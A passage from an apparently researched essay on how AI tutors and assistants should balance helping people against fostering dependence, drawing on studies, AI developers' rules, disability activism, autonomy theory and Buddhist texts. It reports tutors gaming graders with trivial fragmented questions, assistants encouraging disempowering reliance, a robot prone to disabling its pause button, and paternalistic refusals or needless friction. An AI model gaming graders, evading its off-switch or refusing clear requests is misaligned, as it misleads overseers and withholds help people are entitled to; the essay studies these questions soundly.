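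This conclusion may be too strong for human students. The simulated student is a fixed program that can learn nothing in a lesson beyond the text in front of it. Copying does harm people's learning, as in the Turkish school trial, where students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam. A tutor rewarded for students' exam results might therefore learn to stop telling them the answers without a special rule. Macina and colleagues also tested each version only once, on their smallest model.

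Their largest tutor changed its teaching style in ways the reward did not specify. The share of its moves that asked students to justify their reasoning rose from 9% to 22%, and guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. Explaining fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, which is less surprising because the rule against giving away solutions discourages it.

But the tutor completely stopped asking students to work independently. Unless a tutor gradually withdraws its help, which is called fading, a student may keep depending on it. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefits of fading appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one. A student who used this tutor every day might do a lot of good thinking, but only in response to its questions.

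Longer episodes might restore fading. For example, a tutor could help a student with five problems, then be rewarded for how well the student does on five more alone. That would require a simulated student that remembers some earlier lessons and forgets others.

The tutor also rarely encouraged students. Affirmations made up about 2% of its moves both before and after training, and it earned no reward for them. In terms of self-determination theory, the reward covered competence and perhaps some autonomy, but not relatedness.

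### What users reward

Users of a general-purpose assistant often reward it for not holding back. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude classify 1.5 million of its conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to express their own values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the person really values or what they did next.

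In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were romantically interested in. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people who sent messages that Claude drafted or coached later regretted it, and said things like "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The software figure is low partly because Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered.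 A programming student who lets Claude do all her exercises would probably not count either.

To see how users rated such conversations, researchers classified a separate set of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds. Ratings were also higher than average when people appeared to have adopted a false belief, but lower when people showed signs, often by expressing regret, of having already acted against their values. Users therefore seem to rate conversations lower for harm mainly after they have noticed it.

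These ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so people may have liked the clear writing and put up with the bossiness. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that left more to them. Still, a developer who trained an assistant directly on these ratings would reward disempowering conversations slightly more than the rest.

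Developers usually train on the scores of a *preference model*, which predicts the replies that people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to get an assistant to take over. When they generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and picked the one with the highest score, the share of disempowering replies barely changed. This preference model was therefore better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage the behaviour.

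Newer versions of an assistant can also keep less social distance than older ones. Sturgeon and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. The older models show that developers can build an assistant that refuses to act as a user's girlfriend. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building them that way. Anthropic might also have decided that constant refusals were unkind, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

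Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that go against these incentives. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says that helpfulness means caring about people's deep interests and intentions, not pleasing them or naively following instructions. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude may write code for someone who doesn't want to learn how, but should act differently if the person has said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

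The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI also trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. An earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says OpenAI's models should empower users to make their own best decisions.

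These are sensible rules, but a rule changes an assistant only if training rewards following it. Anthropic says its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour and admits that Claude may not always live up to it. Someone, or more likely another model, still has to judge whether a reply served the person's deep interests.

### Questions that only look supportive

The easiest way to satisfy such a judge may be to phrase the answer as a question. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors with low penalties sometimes broke a solution into fragments such as "2+3=?", which left the student only the addition after the tutor had made every decision that mattered. An assistant could do the same to the statistics student by asking, "Could it be that the measure penalises you for each extra variable?" This gives away the explanation, but a careless judge might count it as a guiding question.

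Macina and colleagues' rule against giving away solutions also forbids leaving the student only trivial work, so "2+3=?" should fail. But what counts as trivial depends on the student. Adding two numbers is trivial for someone learning algebra but is the whole lesson for a six-year-old. A judge that sees only the conversation has to guess the student's level.

A better safeguard is to test the student as well. If the questions only look supportive, the student's unaided score shouldn't rise, however highly the judge rates them. The judge can then just rule out bad conversations instead of rating the rest. This still leaves the problems of testing people on their own, and it works only if the test distinguishes copying from understanding, which the simulated student's test mostly failed to do.

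Another danger is needless friction. Suppose an assistant asks a guiding question before every answer, which wastes one minute for people who only want the result but later saves ten minutes for people who want to learn. The questions save time on average only if more than one person in 11 wants to learn. An assistant rewarded for asking guiding questions gets the reward whether or not the person wants to learn. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with clarifying questions, since experienced users may know their request is vague and prefer a quick answer based on reasonable assumptions.

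A rigid rule might also teach the assistant the wrong lesson. Anthropic worries that a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone brings up their emotions could generalise from this and care more about protecting itself than about the person. Training a model never to answer directly might similarly make it unhelpful in general, though the training doesn't have to be that crude.

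An assistant could instead let people choose between the answer and a hint, which takes perhaps five seconds. With the same invented numbers, the offer is worthwhile once about 4% of users want to learn, even if only one in five of them picks the hint. A supportive teacher would do something similar with the student who types "answer?", explaining why it might be worth trying first and then respecting the student's decision. Offering the choice protects autonomy well, but it won't protect the competence of the many people who choose the answer.

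### Whose idea of support?

All of these rewards depend on someone's opinion of what support looks like. Sturgeon and colleagues checked how far graders agree, using a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two AI graders, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed at 0.93 on deferring important decisions but only 0.63 on encouraging learning. The researchers also had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. o3's agreement with their average score was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the others' average was 0.32.

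This is a fair defence of AI graders, because people disagree even more. But a grader can agree with the average crowdworker and still be wrong about teaching. Sturgeon and colleagues would like professional educators to grade the learning test, and they warn developers against trying to maximise the scores.

The results for tutors also vary with the grader. The untrained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave away the solution in 29% of conversations in tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, but in 93% in later tests by Macina and colleagues. The grader may not explain the whole gap, because the later tests also allowed longer conversations and probably gave the model different instructions. Still, a developer who read only one of the papers would get a very different idea of how often this model gives away solutions than one who read only the other.

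Different graders can rank the same tutors differently. Macina and colleagues had AI tutors write the next reply at 500 points in conversations led by human teachers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the grader, gave its own replies 3.85 out of 5 for teaching quality and the new tutor's replies 3.74. A separate scoring model gave the new tutor 9.04 and Gemini 7.63. It also rated the new tutor's reply above the human teacher's 89% of the time. The new tutor may be better than most teachers at choosing what to say next, or the scoring model may overrate replies that ask questions.

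Telling a model the grading criteria can raise its score without further training. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67 out of 1 for avoiding too much help, and 0.97 when Macina and colleagues added the criteria to its instructions. This may be good news, because it suggests that any school could get a more restrained tutor by asking for one in the instructions. But it also means that a high score may reflect only familiarity with the criteria.

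Neither tutor paper tested its tutor on real students, and only such a test can show whether the style works. The Turkish trial tested students but didn't vary how much choice they had. A future trial could randomly assign students to a tutor that always withholds the answer or to one that offers a hint, explains why it might help, and gives the answer if they still want it. A test a week later would show which group had learned more, and researchers could survey the students on whether the work felt like their own. If the students with the stricter tutor learned more but resented it, developers would have to decide whether to reward the tutor that taught more or the one that gave students more choice.

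## Which dependence is a harm, and who decides

A trial comparing strict and flexible tutors would still leave the developer to decide which abilities students should end up with, and whether anyone but the students should choose them. The other remedies involve the same kind of decision. Wang and colleagues' coach improved people's steering because the researchers rewarded and tested steering, while a program handled the thrust. They could have rewarded the coach for also teaching people to control the thrust, or to repair a broken rotor.

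Heitzig and Potham try to avoid choosing which capabilities matter most. They note that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile, and their robot counts every possible goal alike, which is also a choice. In their formula, someone who can reliably achieve any of eight goals loses about 0.19 bits of power if any one of them becomes impossible, whether that goal was reading a letter from a daughter or buying one washing liquid instead of another that works equally well. Losing the ability to read counts as a greater loss only if it makes other goals impossible too.

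### Skills as part of a good life

Heitzig and Potham took inspiration from the *capability approach*, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines a *capability* as a real opportunity to do or be something, and a *functioning* as a capability that someone has realised. A woman with the right to vote lacks the capability to vote if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. If the station is next door and she stays at home, she has the capability without the functioning.

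Sen's capability approach seems to favour keeping people's skills, because someone who has forgotten how to cook has lost an opportunity even if they rarely used it. But a capability can also depend on equipment. Sen compares two people with equal resources, one of whom has a disability. The disabled person may have to spend much of her money on a wheelchair just to get around, and can then go only where a wheelchair can. Sen argues that equal resources don't give people equal opportunities, and his argument doesn't require her to be able to walk. By the same reasoning, someone whose robot cooks whatever they ask for can still eat well as long as the robot works.

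Nussbaum is more specific about which opportunities matter. She derives a list of central capabilities from human dignity and wants constitutions to guarantee them to everyone up to a threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*. A developer could borrow the idea of a threshold, for example by having a tutor insist on basic literacy but make calligraphy optional. But the list describes what governments owe their citizens, and a right to learn something doesn't imply a duty to learn it.

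Some skills may matter for reasons beyond the opportunities they bring. Brian Patrick Green, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defines *moral deskilling* as becoming less skilled at moral decisions through lack of practice, and credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. He expects people to lose this skill as they delegate decisions to AI, unless they make an effort to keep it. Charles Ess warns that AI systems are undermining the opportunities people need to acquire and practise virtues.

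Someone might ask an assistant whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. Even if the advice is excellent, a person who always asks may get worse at noticing what a friend can bear to hear, and they need that skill in the middle of conversations, when they can't consult an assistant.

Ess's warning is a forecast for 2035, and the experiments on fractions and colonoscopies didn't test moral judgement. People have also always asked friends and priests for advice, and have often learned from it. Still, Ess's argument gives a reason to keep some skills even if the helper never fails. Deciding for oneself how to treat people is part of being a friend, while hardly anyone feels that way about calculating depreciation.

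### Independence as control

Many disability activists define independence as control over one's life, not as doing things alone. In *What is Independent Living*, Adolf Ratzka (2003) demands the same choices and control in everyday life that non-disabled people take for granted. The National Council on Independent Living, an American organisation, also wants disabled people to control their options. It lists medical, rehabilitation and charity services among the sources of the problem because they can create dependency. So these activists do consider dependence harmful when the help puts someone else in charge.

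Non-disabled people also depend heavily on others. The disabled writer thesteveway, in *What "Independence" Actually Means When You Can't Get Out of Bed Alone*, points out that other people make their clothes and clean their streets. He argues that they call themselves independent because none of this work happens in their bedroom in the morning. Economists call this the division of labour, and few people would be better off without it.

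The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes theories of *relational autonomy*, which reject the idea that an autonomous person must be self-sufficient. Jennifer Nedelsky, for example, argues that relationships with parents, teachers and friends enable people to become autonomous. Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires actual power over the choices that shape one's life. If she is right, the autonomy of someone who relies on an AI helper depends partly on whether they can overrule it, replace it or switch it off.

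These views can be combined with the case for skill. Ratzka wants disabled people to be in charge of their lives, and Green worries about people who stop making their own moral decisions. Being in control also takes some skill, because people can direct an assistant only if they can still work out what they want.

### Four people who rely on help

The table shows what each reward would tend to favour in four cases if the helper is very capable and nearly always available. The cases are a language learner who asks for a translation, a surgeon who must take over if an AI system fails, a disabled man with a robotic arm, and a taxpayer who never wants to learn tax law.

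| Person | Success | Empowerment | Unaided performance | Supportive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language learner | Translate | Translate on command | Withhold the translation | Offer a hint first |
| Surgeon | Do the operation | Operate on command | Make the surgeon practise | Let the surgeon choose |
| Disabled man | Dress him quickly | Dress him as he directs | Make him practise alone | Ask what he would like |
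| Taxpayer | File the return | File it as she directs | Teach her tax law | Offer to explain |

The language learner is studying Spanish and wants a sentence translated. If the sentence is part of her homework, rewards for success and empowerment would wrongly lead the helper to translate it at once, giving her no practice. But if she is in a pharmacy in Madrid and needs to explain that her son is allergic to penicillin, a reward for unaided performance would wrongly lead the helper to hold back because she might learn more by struggling. Even offering a hint would be silly there. Her long-term goal is the same in both cases, but in the pharmacy getting the translation matters more than learning from it.

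The surgeon's dependence endangers other people. Suppose the system fails once in 1,000 operations and the surgeon has to take over. Suppose also that the patient then dies half the time if the surgeon is out of practice, but only 5% of the time if the surgeon is in practice. Doing every tenth operation by hand would keep the surgeon in practice and save about 0.45 lives per 1,000 operations. This is worthwhile if operating by hand causes fewer than about one extra death per 220 operations done that way. Practising on a simulator would avoid that risk, if it worked as well.

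A reward for success accounts for the harm of a surgeon's dependence only if it also counts the patients on the table when the system fails. An empowerment objective has the same problem unless its calculation includes those failures. Supporting the surgeon's autonomy is also the wrong objective if the surgeon would rather not practise, because the patients would bear the consequences.

The disabled man can dress alone in 90 minutes or with the robotic arm in ten. If practice could cut the 90 minutes to 80, a reward for unaided performance would favour making him struggle with buttons every morning and arrive late for work. A reward for success might get him to work on time but in a shirt he dislikes. A reward for empowerment does better because it values dressing by command as much as dressing by hand. Treating aided and unaided performance as equal is a flaw when training a pilot, but here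 it matches what Ratzka asks for.

Heitzig and Potham's version could still fail him, because their robot becomes more likely to disable its pause button as a person relies on it more. His dependence would also be harmful if the manufacturer could stop repairing the arm or change how it works without asking him. A spare arm or a long repair contract would protect him better than ten minutes' improvement at fastening buttons.

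Rewarding the helper for success works for the taxpayer, provided that success means a correct return and not just a small tax bill. Rewarding it for her unaided performance would lead it to make her study tax law she never wanted to learn. Rewarding effective empowerment can also go wrong, because the helper could earn 3 bits by making her choose among eight ways to depreciate a laptop. She still needs to know enough to notice if the return lists a child she doesn't have, because she signs it.

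When someone relies on an AI helper for her taxes, her ignorance of tax law is fairly harmless because accountants and tax inspectors still know the law. If they all came to rely on the same helper, nobody could tell when it was wrong. Each of them might have good personal reasons not to keep up their knowledge, so asking people one at a time can't settle how much knowledge of tax law a society should keep.

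### Would the person endorse it?

A better rule for most of these cases, proposed in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The taxpayer and the disabled man presumably would endorse theirs. The language learner would endorse hers in the pharmacy but probably not for her homework. The surgeon's case also needs a condition about harm to others, because a surgeon could sincerely endorse a dependence that kills patients.

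The rule resembles what philosophers call *procedural* accounts of autonomy. On these accounts, people are autonomous if they reflect on their motives and values, or are able to, and revise their preferences accordingly. It doesn't matter what they end up preferring. In Harry Frankfurt's influential version, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it.

In Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, a woman buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and treats her own friendships as unimportant. The philosopher Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to have no mixed feelings about this, so by Frankfurt's standard her deference looks autonomous. Many feminist philosophers reject that conclusion.

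If an assistant took the husband's place and chose her clothes, her city and her friends, she might endorse that just as wholeheartedly. Her dependence would then be acceptable under the rule, even though she forms hardly any interests of her own by which to judge it. *Strong substantive* accounts of autonomy avoid this by excluding some preferences, such as a preference to be subservient, no matter how much the person has reflected on them. But then someone has to decide which preferences to exclude, and the rule was supposed to leave that decision to the person.

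Even when people know their own minds, a helper has to find out what they would endorse. It can't reliably infer this from their behaviour, since people who want to learn also accept a lot of help, so asking works better. On Monday, the language learner could tell the helper to give her hints for homework and translations in shops. Late on Thursday, with homework due, she might tell it to just translate the page. She may be tired, or she may have decided on reflection that this homework is pointless. The helper could remind her of what she said on Monday and then do as she asks. If she has changed her mind, the reminder would take only a few seconds of her time.

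Asking people isn't enough when they have only one realistic answer. Human Rights Watch (2017) warned that others could misuse the wording of the UN committee's draft commentary on independent living to suggest that disabled people were "deciding" to live in institutions when they had no meaningful choice. Their decision means little until support services make living elsewhere possible. Similarly, a programmer who says she approves of relying on AI may only mean that she can't meet her deadlines without it. Her employer would learn more by giving her time to practise and then asking again.

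### After years of help

Long reliance can also change the user's judgement that the helper is asking about. In Jon Elster's example, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*. It differs from learning because it happens unconsciously, to avoid the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Sen has documented that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that they have enough.

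Suppose a man has used navigation software for 15 years and no longer cares about finding his own way. He may have learned that he rarely needs to, or he may be avoiding the embarrassment of having lost the skill. If the helper asked whether he cared, he could sincerely say no in both cases.

Someone who relies on navigation software could judge that dependence only slightly more fairly after a month without it. He would be comparing expert directions with being lost, so he would probably choose the directions. Someone who has always navigated well might be too proud of the skill to judge fairly. It may be best to ask people before they start relying on the software, although they would then have to guess what relying on it would be like.

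However, we shouldn't assume that every contented user has simply stopped wanting what they can't have. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and are expected to wear veils in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the propriety and social standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating women in such situations as dupes. Marilyn Friedman even allows that a woman who stays with an abusive husband could be acting autonomously, if she has thought critically about her options.

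Knowing the downside of a choice doesn't prove that a person made it freely, but a helper can at least check whether the person knows it. For example, it could tell the man that without the software he now gets lost on four walks in five, up from one in five, and ask whether he minds. He would have to take some walks without the software to provide those figures.

### Two Buddhist texts on helping

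Some proposals for caring AI draw on Buddhism, as Laukkonen and colleagues do with boundless care, so Buddhist descriptions of help are relevant here. Verse 276 of the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of verses, reads "You yourselves must strive; the Buddhas only point the way" in the *Maggavagga* translation on Access to Insight. A literal translation from National Taiwan University calls the Buddhas "only teachers". A few verses later, the text warns that someone young and strong who makes no effort will not find the path to wisdom.

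The verse supports a helper that gives directions and leaves the effort to the learner, but it is about meditating to gain release from the tempter Mara. Nobody can meditate on someone else's behalf, whereas a robot can build someone else's wardrobe. The verse therefore fits the language learner much better than the taxpayer, and it gives no reason to leave the disabled man struggling with his buttons.

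Wisdom Library's version of the *Lotus Sutra*, an influential Mahayana text, contains a longer story about help. A boy runs away from his father and wanders in poverty for more than fifty years. He comes by chance to the house of his father, who is now very rich, but doesn't recognise him. When the father sends attendants to fetch him, the son faints from fright. The father lets him go, then sends two shabby men to offer him double wages for sweeping dung. Later the father puts on filthy clothes to work near his son and talk to him.

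The son sweeps dung for twenty years and gradually comes to move freely about the house, though he still sleeps in his old hut. When the father falls ill, he has the son learn the accounts. Once the son is more confident, the dying father calls together the king, the ministers and his relatives and announces who the son is. He leaves him everything, and the son is overjoyed.

This is a good argument for helping in stages. The son wasn't ready for a fortune on the day he fainted, and the father gives him more responsibility as he becomes able to take it. The father is also dying, and the son will have to manage the storehouses without him. That gives the father a reason to teach him, which a permanently available helper doesn't have.

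But the father makes every important decision and conceals his reasons. The son never agrees to the plan and shows no desire for the money even after he has learned the accounts. His joy at the end may not count as endorsement on reflection, because by then his father has spent twenty years shaping his judgement. The father was probably right on the first day that his son wouldn't accept the truth, but he went on assuming it for twenty years.

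In the sutra, four disciples tell this story about themselves, with the Buddha as the father. Gene Reeves explains that they are checking whether they have understood the Buddha. They are grateful, and they believe he knew they would have been content with a lesser goal. Concealment is easier to excuse in a father who knows his son's mind and wants to give him everything. An AI helper has to guess what people are ready for, and the company behind it may profit if they never stop using it. The helper could guide people in stages, as the father did, but explain at the start what each stage is for.

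### The charge of paternalism

The father's behaviour is *paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. A helper that refuses to translate a page because its user ought to learn Spanish does the same. Disabled people have particular reason to object. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 5* (2017), writes that others have historically denied them choice and control in all areas of their lives. Ratzka (1989), in *Personal Assistance*, complained that people who use assistance had always had to accept decisions handed down to them.

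Too much help can be just as paternalistic. The State of Minnesota's *The Independent Living Movement* includes "being allowed to fail" in its description of self-determination. A robot that catches every cup before it falls denies that chance to fail to someone learning to hold one.

Defenders of a helper that holds back can reply that no helper is neutral. A chatbot that always answers at once also affects what its users can do, and somebody chose that default. A helper can offer a hint first, show people what they have lost by relying on it, or remind them of a limit they set earlier, and still leave the decision to them. Making the surgeon practise is meant to protect patients, so it isn't paternalistic. Children are different. Ingrid Robeyns explains that for small children, and others who can't make well-reflected choices, Sen's approach often has to focus directly on functionings.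 For a six-year-old, that would mean making sure she actually learns to read.

None of this justifies refusing a clear request from an adult who understands the downside and isn't endangering anyone else. A helper might wrongly conclude that it does if it used a definition of autonomy so demanding that few people's requests counted as truly their own. *Relational* theories that make decent social conditions part of autonomy have this problem. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) argues that using such theories to set limits on paternalism leads to perverse conclusions. For example, if oppressed people don't count as autonomous, anyone could overrule them for their own good, although they may need protection from interference more than most.

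Narayan's standard is much lower. She would treat a choice as autonomous if it comes from a normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and isn't under outright coercion. The Deferential Wife would easily meet this standard, so it is a poor guide to living well, but it is a good guide to when a helper should obey. The helper could translate the page when the learner insists, and still apply a more demanding standard when it decides what to offer her next.

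Institutions sometimes have good reasons to require unaided skill. A hospital can require surgeons to practise, and a language school can ban translators from its exams, because other people rely on the surgeon's skill and the exam's results. The company that makes a helper usually has no such reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticised Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. That criticism would apply even more strongly to a company that decided which skills its millions of users had to keep, because the users couldn't vote it out.
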